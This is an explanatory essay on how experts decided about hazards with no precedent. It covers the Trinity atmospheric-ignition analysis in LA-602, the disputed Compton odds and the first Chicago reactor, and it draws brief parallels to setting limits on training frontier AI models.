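# How expert judgment substitutes for missing theory in first-of-a-kind hazard decisions

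## What is missing when a hazard has no precedent?

A first-of-a-kind hazard is a possible harm from an action that nobody has taken before, so no accident record exists. Before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, physicists had to judge whether the heat could ignite the atmosphere. Thirty years later, biologists had to judge whether bacteria carrying genes from other species could spread disease. The first nuclear reactor, particle colliders and gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it) raised similar questions, as training the most capable AI models does now. Each time, somebody faced a go/no-go decision, which is a choice at a set point between proceeding with an action and holding it back.

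Decision-makers relied on expert judgment because they lacked the usual inputs to a risk assessment. An insurer pricing fire cover can count how many similar houses burned last year, but before the Trinity test there had been no nuclear explosions to count. A complete theory might have made up for the missing data, but in these cases the theory had gaps. The only experiment that would settle the question may be the dangerous act itself.

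### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished three kinds of probability. The first, such as the chance of throwing a six, can be calculated from general principles. The second, such as the chance that a building will burn, has to be worked out from records of many similar cases. The third, which Knight called an "estimate", has no valid basis for grouping cases. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory. The manufacturer can calculate parts of the problem, but his situation is so nearly unique that he can't use a record of similar decisions to work out how likely he is to be wrong.

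Knight reserved "risk" for the first two kinds, where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of cases, and "uncertainty" for the third. First-of-a-kind hazards fall under uncertainty almost by definition.

Knight also qualified this distinction. He wrote that nothing is absolutely unique, so anyone who accepts a loose enough likeness can form a class of cases. The first reactor, for example, could be classed as a new kind of furnace or as another physics experiment, and each class would give a different accident rate. People also state probabilities for unique cases. A manufacturer makes an estimate and then judges how far to trust it. On Knight's account, a figure such as "one in a million" for an unprecedented disaster is therefore a meaningful opinion, stated as a probability, that can't be checked against a table of cases.

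Most of the remedies Knight listed for uncertainty help little with a hazard that has no precedent. Businesses pool many ventures so that losses and gains cancel, or spread one loss over many people so that each loses little. Neither works for a single act whose harm might fall on everyone. Better prediction and control would help, but they require research, which takes time. The remaining remedy is to give the decision to people with better judgment. But Knight noted that people differ in how confident they feel, and that their confidence is largely independent of how good their judgment is.

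### Trans-science

Half a century later, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), called the questions that put experts in this position trans-scientific. They are questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that scientists cannot answer. In one of his examples, 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirem, close to the yearly dose that regulators then accepted for members of the public, would raise the rate by half a per cent. Detecting so small a rise would take about eight billion mice at the 95 per cent confidence level, and 195 million at 60 per cent.

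Weinberg's reactor example is closer to the cases at issue. Engineers estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident by drawing accident trees, in which each branch begins with the failure of one component. They combine the components' failure rates, often known from tests, to get a probability for the whole reactor, which Weinberg put at about one in ten million per year. He called such calculations "obviously suspect" because nobody can check so small a probability directly or prove that the tree includes every way the reactor might fail. A direct check would mean building, say, 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years.

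The second reason is more troubling for anything new. If the tree is missing a branch, the total can be badly wrong even when every number on the tree is right. This is a form of argument failure, in which the reasoning behind a risk estimate is mistaken.

Weinberg regarded only part of the reactor safety question as trans-scientific. He treated it as settled science that a catastrophe would follow if every safety rod in a boiling water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped and nobody had provided a further countermeasure. Everyone who had studied the chance of all the rods failing at once thought it extremely unlikely, but some experts called it incredible and others refused to. A safety debate can thus mix calculations that any competent physicist would accept with a premise that rests on opinion, and outsiders may not see which is which. Weinberg thought the scientist's most important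 duty in such debates was to point out where the science ended, and he complained that neither side in the dispute over low doses of radiation had been quite willing to do so.

His category was arguably too wide. Harvey Brooks, in a reply in the same journal that was also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, asked for a further distinction between questions that the institutions of science can never answer and questions that they cannot answer yet. This distinction is crucial to a go/no-go decision because a delay can help if some years of research would produce an answer, but if no feasible research would, those who wait will face the same choice later and know no more. Experts can disagree about which situation they are in, and it is hard to settle that disagreement by experiment.

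In *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges*, the German reactor physicist Wolf Häfele (1973) explained why testing does not simply supply the missing experience. Engineers have traditionally made machines safe by trial and error. They cannot do this with reactors because the consequences of a failure reach too far. "Every country is too small for that", he wrote, and eventually perhaps the globe is too. So engineers test the pressure vessel, the pumps and the control rods separately. But to judge the whole reactor from these tests, they need a prior idea of how the parts interact, and testing the parts separately cannot confirm that idea.

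Testing larger and larger units has a different problem. A full-scale test depends on so many particular circumstances that, at the extreme, it shows only that one device worked at one time and place. Häfele called such tests "happenings". He concluded that engineers can make the remaining risk as small as they like but never zero, and that arguments about it must stay inconclusive. He assumed that the laws of nature behind a control rod are well understood, and attributed the risk to the endless detail of actual conditions. The problem is worse when the laws themselves are in doubt.

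### Forms of argument

People who have to decide anyway have used a small stock of arguments, which recur from case to case:

- In a bounding argument, someone shows that the harm cannot occur even when every unknown takes its worst plausible value.
- In a natural-analogue argument, someone points out that nature has already run the experiment many times without disaster.
- In a staged approach, the people in charge go ahead in small steps, with a measurement after each and the option to stop.
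- With containment, they put physical, biological or computing barriers around the hazard to keep it from spreading.
- In a comparison with an accepted risk, someone argues that the new danger is no greater than one that people already live with.

A bounding argument, the kind on which the physicists before Trinity mainly relied, is attractive because it does not require a probability. Engineers reason similarly. Weinberg wrote that an engineer who is unsure how a new alloy will behave makes the part strong enough for "the worst conditions he can imagine". But a bound covers only the mechanisms that somebody thought to include. A natural analogue has an advantage here, because natural events include mechanisms that nobody has thought of. However, the analogy holds only if the natural event resembles the planned one in the respects that matter, and deciding which respects matter takes some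 theory.

Staging, or scaling up in small steps, works when problems appear early and in mild form. Makers of jet engines build a full-size prototype and correct it. Weinberg noted that a full-scale prototype is not feasible for a large dam or a big breeder reactor, so the last step is always an extrapolation. If a harm appears only above some threshold, the small steps below it will all look reassuring.

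Containment is the only item on the list that still offers some protection when the reasoning fails, but reactor builders disagreed about whether they needed it. American reactors had containment shells, while Soviet pressurised water reactors had none until shortly before Weinberg wrote. Soviet engineers argued that their primary systems were so rugged that the accident in question was not credible, and that a shell would not hold if the accident were severe enough. Weinberg attributed the difference partly to an influential American safety committee and partly to the American public's access to the debate, and he reported that newer Soviet plants had adopted shells. The first Soviet argument depends on the analysis being right, but a shell is meant to provide protection if the analysis is wrong. The second is a fair objection to any barrier, because the designer has to know roughly what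 it must withstand.

Häfele called comparison with an accepted risk "embedding". In the American dispute over reactor emissions, the critics John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin multiplied the permitted dose of 170 millirem a year by the population of the United States and by a cancer rate taken from much higher doses, and got about 4,000 extra cancers. With a later limit of 5 millirem, the same calculation gives about 120 extra cancers. Häfele replied that no absolute figure can be the right one and that one needs a yardstick. Five millirem is small compared with the average natural dose of about 120 millirem a year, the roughly 20 added by living in a concrete building, and the 50 that moving from Pittsburgh to the Smoky Mountains can add.

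The comparison is persuasive partly because both quantities are in the same unit. A hazard with no natural counterpart has no such unit, so anyone who wants to compare it with, say, the yearly chance of an earthquake must first estimate its missing probability. Some opponents also rejected the method outright because they believed society should never knowingly give up a life, whatever the background rate.

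### Burden of proof

None of these arguments amounts to proof, so if the evidence stays inconclusive, the decision depends largely on whether those who want to act must show that the act is safe or those who object must show that it is dangerous.

Requiring proof of safety and requiring proof of danger both give absurd results if taken literally. As Weinberg insisted, no finite experiment can prove that something is totally harmless, so requiring proof of safety would stop every new technology. Requiring proof of danger fails because the most convincing proof for a first-of-a-kind hazard would be the accident that the decision was meant to prevent.

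In practice, institutions soften the question of who bears the burden of proof by also asking how much that party must show. In the American reactor licensing that Weinberg described, the applicant bore the burden and could not build until a licensing board had found "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not endanger public health and safety. That standard is far lower than proof, and deciding what is reasonable depends on values as much as on physics. Opponents could appear before the board and cross-examine. Weinberg thought such adversarial hearings were a poor way to settle scientific questions, which he would leave to scientific peers, but the best available way to settle trans-scientific ones. The lawyer Harold Green objected that the public's representatives usually know less than the applicant does, and that the regulator's own staff tended to side with the applicant. Weinberg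 answered that many applicants, worn down by slow reviews, saw the staff very differently. Whoever is right about the staff, Green's first point is hard to dispute, because the people who understand a new technology best are usually the ones who want to build it.

AI policymakers face the same problem, known as the "evidence dilemma". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, acting early may lead to useless or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

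### Training an AI model

Developers train a large AI model in two main stages. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* describes the first, pretraining, as learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, which takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The second stage relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and developers reward the outputs they want, such as a correct proof or a program that runs.

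Nobody writes the resulting abilities in by hand. Developers mostly harness what comes out of a simple and "less interpretable process", in the words of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. One thing they can forecast fairly well is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. A common formula, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, set out, is

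L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

where p is the number of adjustable values in the model, d is the amount of data, and the Greek letters stand for constants that researchers fit to smaller runs. As p and d grow, the last two terms shrink and the loss falls towards ε. Even this takes care. In their experiments with small models the pattern was invisible when they tried only 4 settings of the training procedure at each size, and became accurate at 256.

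A forecast of a model's loss does not reliably predict what the model will be able to do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the others, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, or jumped. The jumps are especially hard for a staged approach to handle. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that small models lacking an ability that appears suddenly all perform alike, so their scores don't indicate at what scale it will appear.

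*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), however, reviews research finding that accuracy often follows simple curves under controlled conditions. It also cites findings that models with similar pretraining compute perform very differently after later training. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better methods may remove the difficulty. In Brooks's terms, this looks more like a question researchers cannot answer yet than one they can never answer.

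For now, the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, adds its own gap. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The trend in pretraining loss can also change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed data that OpenAI published on 13 of its models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, some seven times faster.

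Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" as the loss keeps falling, but he wrote, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He proposed that developers commit to limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This would put the burden of proof on the developer. Davidmanheim objects that companies split text into tokens differently, so the same loss per token does not mean the same thing at OpenAI as at Anthropic.

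## How did physicists decide that the Trinity test would not ignite the atmosphere?

The fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the air grew out of an idea for a second kind of weapon. The first bombs were to use fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. In 1941, Enrico Fermi suggested that the heat of a fission explosion might start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller took up the idea and discussed it at Berkeley in July 1942 with Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, and a small group of other theorists. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber.

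### From Berkeley to the test site

In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Teller came into the office one day and asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide can turn into carbon and oxygen and release a lot of energy. If that energy caused enough further collisions, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer called this "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Meanwhile, Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". He thought he had convinced Teller very quickly, and Oppenheimer as soon as Oppenheimer returned.

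*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates Oppenheimer's visit to Compton to the summer of 1942. Oppenheimer took the train from Berkeley to Chicago, and Compton drove him to a lakeside holiday house in Michigan. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* puts the visit in July 1943 and has Oppenheimer travelling from Los Alamos. The earlier date fits Bethe's account better, since he placed the whole episode at Berkeley. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton recalled their conclusion that further experiments were needed to confirm that a runaway reaction in the air was impossible. Oppenheimer and Compton both worried that German scientists were working on a bomb, and according to Nautilus they decided that they had to press ahead and try to quantify the risk on the way.

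Much less is known about the calculations made between that summer and the test. Bethe said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures, but he was speaking forty years later. At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski, whom Bethe regarded as a very good calculator. Teller and Konopinski apparently wrote a report on it in 1943, which historians know of only through references in other documents. So it isn't clear how closely the reasoning people relied on in July 1945 matched the surviving analysis, which dates from 1946.

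A letter from Teller to Fermi in October 1945 suggests that the case for safety was weaker at the time of the test. Teller wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air, and that in his opinion the risk had been greater at Trinity because the physicists had then depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive for making it look safe by comparison. But he was writing to a colleague who knew the physics and had been at the test.

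By July 1945 the question had become a joke among the senior physicists. Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire, which Bethe thought was meant to relieve the tension. Bethe himself worried that the initiator, which he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle. James Conant, a chemist on the project's policy committee, was less sure. When the bomb went off, the flash was so much longer and brighter than he had expected that for an instant he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

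### The argument in LA-602

Thirteen months after the test, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report (LA-602) that stayed secret until the 1970s. They relied mainly on a bounding argument, exaggerating the danger wherever they did not know a quantity.

They began with the condition for a fire to spread. In each new region of air that the reaction enters, fusion must release energy faster than the region loses it. The main loss is radiation. Fusion produces fast nuclei, which share their energy with the particles around them, including electrons. Hot electrons emit X-rays whenever they swerve past a nucleus (physicists call this bremsstrahlung, or braking radiation), and because air is transparent to these rays, the energy escapes. The authors could therefore compare two rates at every temperature T:

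safety factor(T) = energy lost to radiation per second ÷ energy gained from fusion per second

The ignition temperature of the air would be the temperature at which this ratio, the safety factor, fell to 1. If the ratio stayed above 1 at every temperature, the air would have no ignition temperature.

To estimate the gain, the authors first had to decide which reactions mattered. They chose nitrogen with nitrogen, because oxygen, carbon and the rare gases have more stable nuclei and would yield comparatively little. The energy gained per nucleus is then proportional to

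N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume, v is the speed at which two of them approach each other, and σ is the cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to the other. The brackets stand for an average over all the collisions in a gas at temperature T. The last term is the energy released by each reaction, in millions of electronvolts.

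Nobody had measured the reaction cross-section, σ. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" sets it at 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), roughly the full geometrical size of the nuclei, which assumes that every collision causes a reaction. One version of the calculation keeps this value at all energies, and the other reduces it at low energies, where electric repulsion keeps most nuclei apart. The paper also assumes that every reaction releases the full 17.7 MeV, the figure for one especially energetic outcome in which the two nuclei turn into magnesium and a helium nucleus.

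"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also considered two other possibilities. A bomb over the sea could throw up clouds of steam, which would add hydrogen to the air, and the particles from one nitrogen reaction could strike other nitrogen nuclei and cause more reactions. The paper found that neither could add much. Some data were available here, since experiments with neutrons and alpha particles on nitrogen had given cross sections that peaked at about an eighth of a barn, far below the 2 barns already allowed.

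In calculating energy losses, they assumed that the energy released by the reactions goes first to the nuclei and only then passes to the electrons. The electrons therefore stay cooler than the nuclei and radiate less than they would if both were equally hot, which again makes ignition look easier.

Under these assumptions, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The safety factor was enormous at low temperatures but shrank as the air got hotter, reaching its smallest value, about 1.6, just above 10 MeV, or roughly a hundred billion degrees. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" called this decline disquieting.

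A ratio of 1.6 is a small safety margin by itself, but it applied only to conditions that no bomb under consideration could produce. An alpha particle from the nitrogen reaction travels about 57 metres through air, so a smaller hot region would lose much of its energy as these particles escaped. The bomb would have to heat a sphere of about that radius to 10 MeV, and at most about one per cent of a fission bomb's energy would be available to do so. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimates that a bomb capable of this would have a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. It suggests that a deuterium bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb of the same energy, because less of its output would go into radiation. But in a region that large, escaping X-rays would gain still more energy by colliding with hot electrons. This extra loss would stop the reaction before it had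 spread far compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

The argument's weak point was its assumption about how the fire would spread. The calculation of the extra loss treated the reaction as a simple flat front, and the physicists conceded a remote chance that "some other less simple mode of burning" could sustain itself. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through earth shock and radioactive contamination. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

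A natural analogue also suggested that the atmosphere would not ignite. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1946, Bethe compared the bomb with stars. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees, far hotter than the material around an exploding bomb, so nuclear reactions should be rarer near the bomb than in a star. Yet stars burn for a very long time without exploding. In one respect the comparison overstates the risk of ignition, because the inside of a star traps its radiation and the air does not.

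An official history of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb, said that "science and common sense" had ruled out ignition, and cited the general stability of matter in the universe. But some stars do explode, and the history acknowledged that almost nothing was known about what powers novae and supernovae. It relied on the general belief that their energy was gravitational, so its argument from the stability of matter depended on an unsettled question in astrophysics.

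### Later measurements

Physicists laid the experimental foundations in the early 1950s, when the United States was about to test hydrogen bombs. Wiescher and Langanke describe how the worry returned with each increase in the size of the weapons. Hydrogen bombs could release up to a thousand times as much energy as the first fission bombs, and underwater tests involved denser material and more hydrogen. Scientists even considered whether the oxygen in seawater might fuse.

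Alex Zucker, a young physicist at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, built a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, to measure the nitrogen reaction. According to a history from the plant, he had a suitable source of charged nitrogen by November 1950. He began work on the 63-inch machine in the spring of 1951, and it took about nine months to design, build and install. Zucker and Harry Reynolds then measured the reaction's cross section and found it too small for ignition to be a credible threat. Wiescher and Langanke report that it was smaller than the geometrical value Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed, so the bound held. Zucker later recalled that, because of secrecy, nobody had told the experimenters directly why the measurements were wanted.

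In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory published a more general analysis in *Physical Review A*. They ruled out a self-sustaining nitrogen reaction and found that igniting a planet would require an ocean with about twenty times as much deuterium as the Earth's and a bomb of 20 million megatons to set it off. The largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961, yielded 50 megatons.

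All this vindicates the conclusion the physicists reached before Trinity, but it is weaker evidence of how well they could have justified it then. Wiescher and Langanke think the physics was sound, but they write that nobody in 1945 could call ignition impossible without data on the reaction. Bethe took the opposite view, telling Horgan that the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test.

### Compton's three in a million

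Most popular accounts of Trinity give odds of catastrophe. These odds come from "The bomb—the end of the world?", a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck reported an interview with Compton in which he said that it would have been better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. She also reported the odds, but later writers disagree about what they were.

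According to Horgan, Compton approved the test after calculating that the odds of a runaway reaction were "slightly less" than one in three million. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) repeats that version in its report on a proposal that AI companies calculate their own "Compton constant". Nautilus instead describes a limit of three in a million, which is nine times as high. In its account, Compton would let the project continue only if the calculated chance was below that limit, and the scientists' estimate supposedly was.

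The second version is more likely to be what Buck wrote. If three in a million was a limit, "slightly less" makes sense, because it means the estimate came in just under that limit. The other version seems to have merged the limit with the estimate and turned the fraction around. On this reading, Compton named the most risk he would accept, and Buck gave no exact figure for the risk the physicists found.

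Compton may not have named any such limit. Nautilus points out that many of his quotations in the article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and it questions how much of an interview took place.

The radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the number in November 1975 in "The Ultimate Catastrophe", an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Dudley wanted someone to run the calculations again on a modern computer, and the Livermore study appears to have been a response. Bethe answered in the same magazine in 1976. He wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, that there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities". In the 1991 interview, he said that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations, or Konopinski's better ones, so the possibility went on "spooking in his mind".

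Bethe was probably right on this narrow point. No one has found a calculation that yields three in a million, and LA-602 gives a ratio between two rates of energy flow, not a probability of ignition. Converting a safety factor of 1.6 into odds requires a further judgment about how likely the analysis is to contain an omission or a mistake, and that judgment would be what Knight called an estimate.

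But Bethe's phrase "simply impossible", also from this dispute, is stronger than what the physicists said at the time. Time reported that after the war Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". The change of wording is reasonable because the Oak Ridge measurements came between the two statements, but his later certainty is a poor guide to what anyone was entitled to claim in July 1945.

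### How the same physicists' other forecasts turned out

The physicists correctly predicted that the test would not ignite the atmosphere, but one correct prediction is weak evidence that they were reliable. They also made forecasts about the bombs themselves, and several were badly wrong.

The Trinity bomb's yield was about five times what the test's planners had thought most likely. According to Atomic Archive's *Countdown*, an excerpt from a history of Los Alamos, they designed the test for yields between 100 and 10,000 tons of TNT, and on 10 July, six days before the explosion, they thought 4,000 tons most probable. The actual yield was about 20,000 tons. Scientists who were not directly involved ran a betting pool, in which Oppenheimer reportedly chose 200 tons and Teller about 45,000. Isidor Rabi won with 18,000, which he picked only because others had already taken the low numbers.

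The physicists were open about this uncertainty. Shortly before the test, Bethe reviewed what was and wasn't known about the bomb, and the physicist Frederick Reines came away feeling that "we didn't know anything". The laboratory had ordered a 214-ton steel vessel to save the plutonium if the bomb failed. The planners' best guess of the yield was far too low, but they had made safety provisions for up to 20,000 tons of TNT, which was about the actual yield. Those provisions protected people better than provisions based on the best guess would have.

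A fivefold error in the predicted yield would not have made ignition plausible, because LA-602 found that ignition required a bomb many orders of magnitude larger than the one being tested. This gap left room for large errors in predicting the bomb's performance, so it supports the physicists' conclusion more strongly than the factor of 1.6 does.

The physicists were late to recognize the danger of fallout, the radioactive debris that falls back to the ground after a nuclear explosion. General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project, recalled that Joseph Hirschfelder, a Los Alamos physicist, first raised it as a possible real problem only six months before the test. By then the project had already chosen the site. The nearest homes to the north and west were at least 12 miles away and the nearest towns 27 to 30 miles, according to *The Trinity Test*, a draft history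 by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Testing in stages helped with part of this problem. In May 1945, the team blew up about 100 tons of conventional explosive threaded with tubes of radioactive liquid, to calibrate their instruments and see where the radioactive material would go. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr 2021) reports that about 98 per cent of the material rose into the sky, much more than the team had predicted, and that the smoke quickly reached 15,000 feet. Louis Hempelmann, the doctor in charge of radiation safety, later judged it very unlikely that any of the material had come down as contamination. But the team could not tell from a chemical explosion how a cloud from a blast 200 times as strong would behave.

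About three weeks before Trinity, Oppenheimer wrote that even on "the most extreme assumptions" no community would receive a serious dose of radiation, and that he thought nobody outside the area under the project's control would be measurably exposed. He was wrong on the second point, as fallout came down on ranch country beyond the site, where CDC's map marks a "Hot Canyon". The planners had also prepared in case the forecast was wrong. Carr describes a detachment of 144 soldiers with 140 vehicles, ready to evacuate people, and a press release written beforehand saying that gas shells had exploded in an ammunition dump.

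The worst prediction error came nine years later, on 1 March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) gives the expected yield as 6 megatons and the actual yield as 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers believed that only one, lithium-6, would react. The other, lithium-7, turned into tritium, an excellent fusion fuel, far faster than they expected. The fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people and caused a disputed number of deaths.

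Bravo may not have been the only test to exceed its predicted yield. Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, a magazine-style chronicle from the period, states that a hydrogen explosion in November 1952 released more than five times the energy its creators predicted. The chronicle relied on press reports for its Bravo figures, so its numbers deserve less weight than official ones.

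Nielsen compares Bravo with the ignition calculation and is glad that the physicists made their mistake about lithium rather than the atmosphere. The comparison is uncomfortable because both problems required physicists to list the nuclear reactions that might matter in conditions nobody had created before. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave the poorly measured nitrogen reaction the largest cross section they could justify. The designers of Bravo were predicting a yield, so for lithium-7, also poorly measured, they used the value they thought correct, which was close to zero. If they had looked for the worst case instead, they might have counted all the lithium as fuel.

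The physicists also made errors that overestimated how easily fusion would start. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 the Berkeley group had thought it might be very easy to ignite liquid deuterium with a fission bomb. Weapons designers learned only after Trinity that it was very difficult. This was reassuring in retrospect, because nitrogen is much harder to fuse than deuterium, so a bomb was unlikely to ignite the air by accident.

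### Who was consulted, and who could stop the test

The only people known to have examined the ignition question before the test were themselves working on the bomb. They were Compton and the theorists at Berkeley and Los Alamos, who included some of the best nuclear physicists alive. An outside panel could hardly have found a better expert than Bethe, who had worked out how the Sun produces its energy, though an outsider could have contributed independence. To his credit, Teller, who raised the alarm, also helped write the analysis that dismissed it, but no one whose career and war aims were separate from the bomb checked the result.

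Nobody in these accounts takes the question to President Roosevelt, President Truman or Congress before the test. Conant, a senior civilian adviser, knew of it, but there is no sign that his committee formally reviewed it. Asking the people living nearby would have broken secrecy, and even the builders who laid out the test site did not know what it was for. The German leadership did hear about the danger. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and did not get a clear answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted". The Germans gave up on a bomb for other reasons, mainly because they doubted that they could finish one in time.

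In early 1946, before a series of tests that was to include an underwater explosion, Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the bomb might start a fusion reaction in the water. Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who studied matter at high pressure, admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. But he argued that even the best minds have "not imagination enough" to foresee what happens far into new territory, and that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. He also feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that the safety argument had been flimsy. Someone forwarded the letter to Groves, but it isn't clear that it changed anything. LA-602 followed five months later, so the letter could have prompted it.

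On the night of the test, the project made a clear go/no-go decision about the weather. Rain could concentrate the fallout, and the wind had to carry the cloud away from inhabited areas. Shortly before five in the morning, the test director, Kenneth Bainbridge, and the meteorologist, Jack Hubbard, consulted Oppenheimer and Groves's deputy, General Thomas Farrell, by telephone. According to Atomic Archive, one dissenting vote could have called off the test. The physicist Donald Hornig also sat at a switch that could stop the firing sequence in its last seconds. The ignition question was never put to a named group whose members could veto the test. Compton and Oppenheimer had decided in 1942 to go ahead while others calculated, and after that the work continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it.

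The timetable affected the fallout decision most directly. Hubbard had picked 18 to 21 July as the best period for the weather and 12 to 14 July as his second choice, and had mentioned 16 July only as a possibility. At the end of June the project's leaders set the test for 16 July, the earliest date by which the divisions could be ready. Carr says they hurried because Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether he had a working weapon. It was raining that night, and the team waited from four o'clock until half past five for the sky to clear. They had chosen the early hour for secrecy, so that fewer people would see the flash.

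Germany surrendered in May 1945, which ended the race that had persuaded Compton and Oppenheimer to press on in 1942, but the war with Japan was still going on when the bomb was tested. There is no record that anyone reopened the ignition question because of Germany's surrender. In Harvey Brooks's sense, physicists could not answer the question yet, but it was within their reach. Compton and Oppenheimer had agreed at the lake that it needed experiments. When the government later wanted the nitrogen measurement, Zucker and his colleagues needed little more than a year to build the equipment and begin. Wartime laboratories might have taken longer, and few of the physicists involved would have thought the measurement justified the deaths a delay would cause, given how strong they believed the theoretical case to be.

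## Why was the first reactor thought safe enough to start in Chicago?

In December 1942, two and a half years before the Trinity test, physicists on the same wartime project started the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a disused football field in Chicago. A reactor sustains a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, and some of these split further nuclei. Nobody had sustained such a reaction before, but the physicists could approach the critical point in small steps and measure how close they were, which they could not do with the ignition of the atmosphere.

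### A pile under the football stand

Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory, had planned to build the reactor in the Argonne Forest, about 25 miles from the city. By late October the construction workers there were on strike, and it soon became clear that the site would not be ready until the end of the year, according to UChicago News' *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction*. In his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *He was invited by Compton* (2025), General Groves called the labour trouble "not particularly serious" but thought the time allowed for construction had been too short even without it. Compton had predicted a chain reaction by 1 January 1943, and his staff feared that the Germans were ahead of them.

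Fermi, who led the experiment, told Compton that he could run it safely on the university campus, under Stagg Field, where physicists had already built smaller test assemblies. Fermi had calculated that the reaction would take some minutes to double its power, and Compton checked the calculations. Compton wrote in his memoir that there would be ample time to make adjustments "if this proved correct".

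Compton then told Fermi to go ahead, but did not inform the university's president, Robert Maynard Hutchins. Hutchins was a lawyer by training, and Compton felt he "was in no position to make an independent judgment of the hazards involved". Compton admitted that by every rule he should have taken the matter to his superior. But he reasoned that Hutchins, thinking of the university's welfare, could only have said no, and that "this answer would have been wrong".

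These are two different reasons, and the second is harder to defend. If the problem was that Hutchins knew no physics, Compton could have found him an independent adviser. By keeping quiet, Compton avoided a refusal from the one person on campus with the authority to give it. According to a later UChicago News explainer, people still debate whether Hutchins knew anyway, and nobody notified the mayor of Chicago or any other elected official.

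Compton also had not told Groves or the S-1 Executive Committee, the scientists supervising the project. They found out in November, about when Fermi's crews began stacking the reactor. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes "a brief scare", in which the committee pictured a chain reaction running out of control in a crowded city. British scientists had also just questioned whether the reactor would lead to plutonium for a bomb, as planned. Groves and a group that included Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer took several days to satisfy themselves that the experiment posed little danger, rested on sound theory and would probably lead to plutonium.

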